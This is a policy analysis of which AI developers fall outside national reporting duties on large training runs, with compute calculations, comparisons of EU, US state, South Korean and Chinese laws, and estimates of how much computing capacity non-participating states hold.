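# AI developers outside any national reporting duty: who they are and how much they could build

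## How monitoring through company reports works, and what it can miss

Governments can use company reports to learn who is building the most powerful AI models, and when. Under a reporting duty, developers are legally required to tell a public authority about a model, a training run or an incident. The authority then shares what it receives with its counterparts abroad. A few jurisdictions already impose reporting duties, but international sharing of the reports exists mostly as proposals from academics and policy institutes.

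Governments that monitor AI development through company reports learn little beyond what the law requires someone to report. AI development that no law requires anyone to report is the system's blind spot. Estimates of its size can differ widely, even between people who agree on the facts, because there is more than one sensible way to measure it.

### From a training run to a shared report

Developers train a model by having computers repeatedly adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using large amounts of data. The usual measure of this effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

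The laws and proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Regulators would rather know what a model can do, but Belfield points out that people often discover this only after training, or even after release, whereas a developer can estimate training compute in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the most dangerous AI development, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability in the *Summary* (2026) of its verification work.

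Under Belfield's proposal, a company's engineers estimate the compute a planned training run will need and, if it exceeds the threshold, notify their government before they begin. Further duties cover model security, large data centres and safety test results. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, then pass the information on. For example, one institute might tell its partners that a company intends to begin training on 1 September. Eventually, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would align national rules and monitor firms and computing clusters. Under a lighter design by Trager and colleagues, an international body would certify whole jurisdictions, which could leave the details of individual runs with national authorities.

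*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that sets out the same chain in legal language. Each state must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP to a central technical body before the run starts, and must include the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total compute. That body shares information about the declared runs with the United States and China. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and does not regulate those below 10^22 FLOP.

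Every later step depends on the figure that the developer supplies at the start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported compute. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed the relevant runs.

### Counting operations and chips

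The compute counted towards a threshold can be calculated by hand. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) multiply four quantities: the number of chips, the time they run in seconds, each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and the utilisation, which is the fraction of that peak the chips achieve.

Take 2,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* specification gives a peak that works out at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, once one leaves out a shortcut called sparsity that doubles the advertised figure. Let them run for 90 days at 50% utilisation, the value in the Commission's own worked examples:

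2,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.5 × (7.776 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Whether this cluster gets reported depends on the threshold. It passes the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^22 after about 84 minutes and 10^25 after 58 days. Reaching 10^26, which Belfield describes as the emerging standard in 2024, would take about 19 months.

The "8-bit" above is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. In 16-bit format the same chips run at half the speed, so 90 days would yield only 7.7 × 10^24 operations. An outsider who knows the size of a cluster but not the number format therefore faces a twofold uncertainty, on top of any others. The European Commission counts all operations equally whatever their format, and accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, the Commission does not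 require the total to include the compute that went into the larger model. A good part of the small model's ability can therefore come from computation that its reported figure does not include.

Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The *AI Chip Sales* database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3. Scher and colleagues define the unit by 16-bit speed instead, which usually makes little difference because most chips run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Both definitions use rated speeds, and real performance can be lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. The cluster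 in the example would be about 1/7,500 of that.

### Reports compared with sensors

Nuclear tests can be monitored without relying on anyone's report. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has an International Monitoring System, which will consist of 337 facilities in 89 countries. Over 90% of the facilities were running by July 2026, according to the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026). They detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. An explosion produces such signals whether or not the government responsible has signed the treaty, and the network has detected the declared tests of North Korea, which never joined. The network can miss small explosions, and the CTBTO puts the limit at roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima explosion. An AI training run produces no signal equivalent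 to the shock wave. Satellites and power data can reveal a large data centre without its owner's consent, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five such methods. However, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that one state cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of another's computations by its own efforts. Company reports fill that gap only where a law requires the company to report.

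### Developers who owe no report

An unreached developer is one that owes no report under any law. A company that owes a report but conceals its training run or understates the compute has broken a duty, and authorities can respond by demanding documents, protecting whistleblowers and imposing fines. Stricter enforcement reduces this kind of cheating, but it does not affect developers that have no duty to report. An estimate of the blind spot should therefore exclude companies that cheat and count them separately.

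Writers on verification often draw a different distinction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for instance, separates undeclared uses of declared computing clusters from undeclared clusters. This helps inspectors, but it doesn't match the legal distinction between parties, which are states that have joined the monitoring arrangement, and non-parties. A hidden cluster may be a plain violation in a party but breaks no promise in a non-party.

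Unreached developers fall into four groups.

- Companies in non-party states have no duty towards the arrangement, and even where their own government demands a report, it need not pass the contents on.
- State-run and military projects can escape because a duty written for companies does not bind the government itself.
- Many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, stay below the thresholds, benefit from exemptions, or only fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further with far less compute than the original took.
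- Groups that train across many small sites may have no single large facility, and sometimes no single owner, to which a duty could attach.

That last group includes both distributed and decentralised training, which are easy to confuse. In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several distant sites belonging to it or its suppliers, so a law can at least name that organisation. In decentralised training, many independent contributors train one model together over the internet, and nobody owns all the hardware.

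How far each group escapes the reporting duty depends on how the rules are drafted. The treaty text by Scher and colleagues puts the duty on states and covers runs by the state itself, so a military project in a state that joined would have to be reported. A scheme that copied only the company duties would not cover that project. For states that don't join, both Scher and colleagues and Belfield would cut off access to advanced chips rather than rely on reports. Whether that would work depends on supply chains, but the choice suggests that people who design these systems do not expect reports to reach everyone. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they concentrate on keeping known, monitored chips from misuse and give less attention to finding computing capacity outside that monitoring.

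### Four measures of the blind spot

"How much would such a system miss?" has at least four reasonable answers.

The share of models is the fraction of models above some size that come from unreached developers. The share of computing capacity is the fraction of the world's H100-equivalents that unreached developers hold. The lag is the time by which the best unreported model trails the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at that moment. The fixed-capability test is a yes-or-no measure of whether any unreported model has passed a particular level of dangerous ability.

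A hypothetical world shows how much these can differ. It has ten developers and a million H100-equivalents, and each developer has trained one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers A to D report, and the other six have no duty to report.

| Developer | Type | H100-equivalents | Months behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Company, reports | 400,000 | 0 |
| B | Company, reports | 300,000 | 1 |
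| C | Company, reports | 180,000 | 4 |
| D | Company, reports | 80,000 | 9 |
| E | Company in a non-party | 12,000 | 15 |
| F | Military project | 10,000 | 22 |
| G | Open-weight developer | 8,000 | 18 |
| H | Open-weight developer | 5,000 | 24 |
| I | Company in a non-party | 3,000 | 26 |
| J | Decentralised group | 2,000 | 30 |

Six of the ten models go unreported, so the system misses 60% of models but only 4% of capacity. The best unreported model, E's, is 15 months behind. But suppose a model becomes seriously useful to someone planning a biological attack at the level A reached 20 months ago. E and G have both passed that level, so the system fails the fixed-capability test.

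Most of the results would change if E to J came under a reporting duty and B's government took over the company and classified its work. The missing share of models would fall to 10%, the missing share of capacity would rise to 30%, and the lag would shrink to one month. The fixed-capability test would still fail, this time because of B. It would pass in both versions if the danger began only at a level that A reached last week, so the test means little until someone specifies the danger.

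In practice, an arrangement could cover most of the world's AI computing power and still miss a developer only months behind the leaders. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. If every state except China joined, and every developer in them had to report, the arrangement would miss roughly a tenth of that capacity. Yet Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

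Which measure to use depends on the decision at hand. The share of models suits a regulator who keeps a register, or a testing institute planning its staffing around how many models will appear without prior notice. It is also the easiest of the four measures to distort, because it depends on the minimum size chosen and on whether fine-tuned copies count as models.

Capacity matters more to states negotiating a ceiling on training, because it sets an upper limit on what outsiders could build. It is a weaker guide to what they are building now. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, as MIRI observes, so the same hardware could be doing a great deal of training or none.

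The lag is the relevant figure for estimating how long a pause could last, or how long a company could hold back a model before others offer something similar. Scher and colleagues use it this way, and add that a joint halt by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

The fixed-capability test is the one that matters to a health ministry or a cybersecurity agency, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. The case for company reports also looks weakest on this test. Belfield argues that regulators can concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies, since no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise the money for a frontier run. This is a fair argument about capacity and lag, but it does not settle whether a smaller developer could reach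 last year's level. Belfield also accepts that better algorithms or advances in distributed training would weaken the proposal.

Better algorithms are the main reason to expect trouble here. Each year, it takes less training compute to reach a capability that someone has already reached. This trend is called catch-up progress, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that it could enable more actors to violate an agreement. In the first version of the invented world, suppose every developer keeps its present distance from the frontier and its present share of the chips. F passes the danger level after two months, H after four, I after six and J after ten. By then all six unreported developers are beyond it, but the share of models is still 60%, the share of capacity is still 4% and the lag is still 15 months.

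## Reading the laws for whom they leave out

The example assumed that developers E to J owed no report. Whether a real developer owes one depends on the wording of a handful of laws. The European Union, California, New York, South Korea and China have all adopted rules that require some AI developers to report certain information to a public authority. The United States has no general federal AI statute, but the federal government can put heavy pressure on companies it already knows about.

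The table gives the position in December 2026. New York's law is on the books but takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | What ties a foreign developer to it | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, including public bodies | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Placing the model on the EU market | Exclusively military, defence or national security use; research before release |
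| California, SB 53 | A "person" (undefined) who trains a frontier model; the heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue | More than 10^26 FLOP | No clause on this; probably some link with California | Terms of federal contracts that conflict with the law |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nongovernmental persons and groups; same revenue line as California | More than 10^26 FLOP | A model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Government bodies; academic research at accredited New York universities; the Empire AI consortium |
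| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI businesses, including state bodies that act as one | 10^26 FLOP, alongside other criteria | Effects on the Korean market or Korean users | AI solely for defence or national security |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Organisations and individuals that offer a service to the public | A public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people; no compute threshold | Serving the public in mainland China | Research and internal use without a public service |
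| US federal framework | Nobody; developers may volunteer | A classified test of cyber capability | None | Creates no legal duty |

### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the advance notice that monitoring proposals rely on. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider (roughly, the body that develops a model and puts it on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives much the same reason for the early deadline as Belfield does, which is that training runs require planning.

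The notification must include the information showing that the model met the threshold, so the Commission should receive a compute figure. A provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody notified, and it must publish a list of the models with systemic risk. That list may have gaps for now because, according to the European Commission, providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

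California's law has a threshold ten times higher and requires different reports. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), anyone who starts training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP becomes a "frontier developer". If a critical safety incident occurs, such as a loss of control that injures someone, the developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report on its website with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Neither the incident report nor the release report has to state the training compute.

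Only "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must regularly send the state anything else. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers.

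A start-up with billions in investment and no product could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and keep it in-house. It would have a duty to report critical incidents, but if none happened, California would never hear from it. An estimate of unreached developers should therefore include such a company until it has something to report. The legislature knew that it was leaving smaller developers out, and wrote in the bill's findings that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future, which might call for further legislation.

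New York copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The threshold and the revenue line match California's, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cuts the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must also file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and it must renew the statement at least every two years. New York will therefore have a register of large developers, but not of their training runs.

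South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires AI businesses to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any system above a compute threshold, and to send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, alongside other criteria.

Unlike the other laws, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, contain no compute threshold. A provider whose public service can influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. A small chatbot company may therefore have to file, while a company that trains an enormous model only for its own researchers does not. The Western laws and South Korea's tend to cover the developer of the enormous model and leave out the small chatbot company.

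The 90-day run on 2,000 chips from the earlier calculation falls between the two thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If the developer sold the resulting model everywhere, it would have to notify the EU and, for a public chatbot, make a filing in China, but it would not have to report to California, New York or South Korea. A fixed threshold also covers different developers as training gets cheaper, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from January 2027.

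The laws make little provision for sharing the reports with other countries. California's officials may send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the list doesn't include foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones.

### The federal government's voluntary framework

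The United States had a federal reporting duty for a little over a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

The replacement is a voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well they can carry out cyber operations. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that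 nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much blunter tool, export-control law, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). While they were in force, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

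The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, and that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its author, Adam Conner, wrote on the subject again in the legal publication Lawfare in October. The argument is persuasive as a description of how Anthropic and OpenAI now have to behave, but it is weaker evidence that American developers in general owe the government a report. During the dispute, Lawfare noted that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. This kind of pressure works on a company that officials are already watching, but a developer they have never heard of has no reporting rule to consult or form to submit.

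It also could not look up the framework, which the administration reportedly finished in early August and has kept secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders do not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents the sharing of models with foreign governments. Anyone planning an international arrangement needs to know whether it prevents sharing, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. If it does, even a developer that cooperates fully with Washington could remain unknown to everyone else.

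The state laws may not last either. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, the law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026. If either effort removed the California and New York reporting duties and no federal duty replaced them, the only reporting duties left for American companies would be those that come with selling abroad.

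### Defence and national security

Article 2 of the EU Act, as reproduced by activemind.legal, excludes AI systems put on the market or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that the exclusion applies to public and private bodies alike, so an arms manufacturer benefits as much as a ministry.

Two details limit the exclusion. A company that sells the same model to an army and to the public cannot rely on it, because the model's use is not exclusively military. The clause also refers to AI *systems*, whereas the duty to notify applies to general-purpose AI *models*, which the Act treats as a separate category. Read literally, a contractor that trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and marketed it only to armed forces might still have to notify. A neighbouring sentence suggests otherwise, because it leaves member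 states' powers over national security untouched, and governments would probably invoke it. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, adds that it is hard in practice to separate national security, which is outside the Act, from public security, which the Act covers.

South Korea has a similar rule for AI developed and used solely for defence or national security. California has no general defence exclusion, but its law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract could override the duty to report. California and New York both exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and let developers redact material in their published documents for national security reasons.

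The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), the first binding international treaty on AI, has broader exemptions than any of these. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence. It also lets a state exempt activities that protect its national security interests, provided they respect international law and the state's democratic institutions. The security clause doesn't contain the word "exclusively" or "solely", so a state could invoke it for a project that also has civilian uses. The convention doesn't require companies to report training runs, but it shows what governments were willing to sign, and negotiators who used it as a model for a monitoring treaty would start from a text that excludes military AI.

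### Research, open weights and public bodies

The EU Act largely doesn't cover a model that exists only inside a laboratory. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify as soon as a developer knows its model will cross the threshold, which may be months before release. The most workable reading is that the early notice applies to developers who intend to offer the model in the EU, since a developer with no such intention never becomes a provider.

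Companies that use a model only for their own internal processes normally fall outside the rules, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) does not extend that exception to models with systemic risk. A company in Paris could not avoid notifying by keeping a very large model to itself. A company outside the EU that uses its model only in its home country falls outside the rules even without the exception.

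California's and New York's laws cover more of what developers do internally, because the risk summaries from large developers concern internal use. The issue is still open at the federal level. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that developers should have to disclose any sufficiently capable system, at any stage of development.

Publishing a model's weights does not remove the EU duty to notify. The Act exempts open-source providers from some paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. California's law has no exemption for open-weight models, and it defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, a description that fits publishing weights.

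Federal law offers little help with open-weight models. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. Export controls also have a practical limit, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

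The laws also differ on whether a government body can have a duty to report. The EU's definition of a provider, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "a public authority, agency or other body", and South Korea's definition of an AI business includes state agencies. New York's law excludes government bodies, because the codified text at Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines a "person" as an individual, a company or some other nongovernmental organisation or group. California's law also uses the word "person", but without defining it.

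### Five developers put to the test

The five developers below are invented. Each represents a common way of escaping a reporting duty, and the table shows the point at which each one escapes it.

| Developer and training compute | EU | California | New York | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in a state with no AI law, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Not on the EU market | No link with the state | Model not developed or running there | No Korean users | No public service there |
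| US defence laboratory, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Not on the market; military use only | Federal body | Not a "person" | No effect on the market; defence use only | No public service |
| University consortium, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Unclear: is a free academic release "commercial"? | Below 10^26 | Below 10^26 | Below 10^26 | No public service |
| Firm fine-tuning a published model, 10^23 FLOP on top of 2 × 10^26 | Modification too small | Did not itself use 10^26 | Did not itself use 10^26 | No Korean users | No public service there |
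| Volunteer network, 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Below 10^25 | Below 10^26 | Below 10^26 | Below 10^26 | No public service |

The company has 50,000 H100s, which could complete its run in about 70 days at 50% utilisation. It sells a closed model to customers at home. The run exceeds every compute threshold in the table, and the company escapes the reporting duties only because of where its customers are. If it opened its service to Europeans, it would have to notify the Commission and appoint a representative in the EU, a requirement that Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists for providers based elsewhere.

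A developer that publishes its model's weights could be subject to New York's law even if it has no customers there. The law applies to models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, and anyone with a server in Manhattan could download the model and run it. Whether New York could enforce a duty against a company with no office, staff or assets in the United States is a separate question.

The defence laboratory belongs to the US government and trains a model for military planning. New York's definition of a person excludes it. California's does not clearly exclude it, but under the US Constitution a state generally cannot regulate a federal agency without the consent of Congress. If the laboratory belonged to a European defence ministry instead, it could count as a provider under the EU AI Act, whose definition includes public authorities. The Act would still not apply, because the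 laboratory puts nothing on the market and uses the model only for military purposes.

If the US government hired a private company to do the same training, the company would be a "person" under New York's law and a frontier developer under California's. It would have to report critical incidents to New York, and also to California unless the federal contract prevented it. So part of a military programme can fall under a reporting duty when a contractor does the work, even though the agency that ordered it has no duty to report.

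The university consortium is the only one of the five whose position is in real doubt. Its training run would take about 117 days on the 2,000-chip cluster and use twice the compute of the EU threshold. The universities publish the weights for free. Under the EU Act, placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Under the Commission's guidelines, offering a model for download from a public repository is one way of placing it on the market, which suggests that the consortium must notify. The universities could reply that academic research is not a commercial activity. If they lost that argument, they would have to settle which of them is the provider, which under the guidelines is usually the project's coordinator.

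A training run above 10^26 FLOP would change the American answers. New York would still exempt its accredited universities for academic research, along with Empire AI, the state's academic computing consortium, but California has no such exemption. A private Californian university that trained the model itself would be a frontier developer. It might well count as a large frontier developer, because many big research universities take in more than $500 million a year.

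The fine-tuning firm takes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, adds 10^23 FLOP of training on biology and sells the result to American laboratories. The extra training would take the 2,000-chip cluster about 14 hours. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider in the EU only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. This firm would have to use nearly 700 times as much compute to reach that threshold.

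California and New York count both the original training and later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute, so the firm's product is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier *developer* as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute to train the model. On the most natural reading, the firm does not meet that definition and has no duties under either law. South Korea might treat the firm differently if it had Korean customers, because the duty there depends on the total compute behind the system. If the firm offered a public chatbot in China, it might have to file there despite its small size.

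The volunteer network trains its model in a decentralised way, across 3,000 members in 40 countries. The model took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is below every threshold that triggers a report. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* gives 10^23 FLOP as the EU's indication that a model is general-purpose. The network's model exceeds that figure, but the Act does not require a notification at that level.

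If the network's run grew a thousandfold, its compute would no longer exempt it from reporting, and its duty would depend on whether the law can require an informal group to report. New York's law addresses this by including a "group of persons acting in concert" in its definition of a person. The EU's term "other body" might or might not cover an informal network, and California's undefined "person" leaves the same doubt. Even in New York, someone would have to take responsibility for sending the report. Because the network has no revenue, it would not count as a large developer, so the state's civil penalties for failing to report would not apply to it.

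## Companies in states that do not take part

The first of the five invented developers trained a model far above every threshold but owed no report, because all its customers were in a country with no AI law. The number of real companies that could end up in that position depends mostly on which states stay out of the arrangement. AI chips are so concentrated that if the United States alone refused to take part, most of the world's computing capacity would fall outside the arrangement, whereas dozens of smaller states could refuse without adding much to the capacity outside it.

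### Where the chips are

In October 2026, Epoch AI published the shares quoted earlier, about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 for the United States and 10% for China. According to its *Geopolitics of AI* page, they are based on customs records and domestic production figures. The method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips must cross a border before use. The American share is still growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, puts it at 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip does about half as much as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this gap to weaker chip models and export controls.

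Customs records are an awkward source for counting the AI chips in a country, because many chips enter inside other products, and AI chips usually arrive in servers. The United States has about a quarter of the world's economy but reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, when world chip exports were around $800 billion, according to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*. Taiwan supplied 36% of American server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5%, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. To count the chips, someone has to trace them from Taiwan through a Mexican factory, and then convert the declared value of a server into a number of chips. If a buyer moves the server to another country without declaring it, the chips can be counted in the wrong country.

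*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a different method, cataloguing individual supercomputers, and found similar shares, with about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the American share more credible. The Chinese share is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and information about the rest is scarce. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres are in China, but others could be missing from that count for the same reason. A range of 10% to 15% is safer for China than 10% alone.

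Training is even more concentrated than chips. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models, splitting each multinational model's compute equally among its countries. The United States and China account for nearly all of it, although about 18% of computing power since 2022 has gone to other countries. Some of this difference comes from missing data, because the total leaves out models without a compute estimate, and the database might not include a secretive developer in a small country. But much of the capacity in other countries probably runs finished models or serves American and Chinese customers.

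### Location, owner and user

In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Customs records list such chips under the country where they arrived, and a list of owners puts them under the buyer, so neither would show that Tencent was using them. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. In 90 days at 50% utilisation in 16-bit format, they could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which is above the Californian threshold.

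Tencent is not unusual. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. These rentals were legal under American law when the Carnegie Endowment described them in May 2026. Nobody knows their total capacity. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from the same month, gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents and describes the bottom of the range as more likely. It also cites analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who estimate about a million, enough to raise the computing power available to China by at least 80%.

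The American government has since tightened the rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that month that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such chips entirely. The rule could also help with monitoring, since a data centre operator applying for a licence presumably has to tell the American government something about its customers. But it does not replace a reporting duty on developers, because a licence can show that a Chinese company rents 30,000 chips without showing whether it uses them to train one very large model or to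 answer customers' questions.

Under international law, a state can claim authority over a data centre because it is on the state's soil (the territorial principle) or because one of the state's companies operates it (the nationality principle). *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States to see how far the two principles give authority to different states. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share was 56% by value. Chinese companies operated projects worth 5% of the total, though Richardson and colleagues think this is an underestimate. Their data come from public announcements up to the third quarter of 2024, and they could find no operator for projects worth 36% of the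 total.

A government that claims authority over a data centre may not get its way, especially if another government also has a claim to it. Liu and Turobov (2026) write in *AI supply chain country report* that, across the whole supply chain, neither a link through a country's companies nor one through its territory establishes government control on its own. They linked Swiss companies to nine positions in the chain but found only one on Swiss territory, while Vietnam had one through its companies and four on its territory.

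If China stayed out, a reporting duty on developers alone would miss Tencent's training runs, including any on chips rented in Japan, even if Japan joined. Japan could reduce the gap by requiring its cloud providers to report large customers. Those reports would show who was renting the chips and for how long, but not necessarily what they were training. Developers in rich countries also rent chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

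### Three possible memberships

The table compares three arrangements, assuming that every party makes all its developers report large training runs. The figures are rough, and the adjustments are explained below the table.

| Who stays out | Share of capacity missed, by location | Share missed after adjusting for rental or ownership | Lag of the best unreported model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | About 72% | Depends on how much American companies owe abroad | None |
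| China | 10–15% | About 14–22% | About six months |
| Everyone except the United States and China | About 18% | About 8% | A couple of years |

If the United States stays out, the arrangement misses most of the world's AI computing capacity and the frontier of AI development. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. American companies still have to notify the European Commission about the largest models they sell in Europe, so a European-led arrangement could learn about many of the models they release. It would learn much less about the models they keep for their own use, which may be the most capable.

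If China stays out, the missing share is much smaller. It comes to between 14% and 22% after adding 670,000 to a million rented H100-equivalents, which is 4% to 7% of the world total at the start of 2026. For anyone considering a pause, the six-month lag mentioned earlier, which Scher and colleagues estimated, matters more than the share. China already requires some of its companies to file details of their services, but it could keep that information to itself if it did not take part.

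The last case leaves the smallest share missing after adjustment, and its best unreported model is the furthest behind. But the case is unrealistic because the European Union, Japan and South Korea would probably join if both the United States and China had, so the 18% is an upper limit. It would fall further if the parties also required reports from their own companies' data centres abroad. If American companies run 56% of foreign AI capacity by value, as Richardson and colleagues' data indicate, about 8% would remain. This estimate assumes that spending is a good guide to computing power and that announced projects get built.

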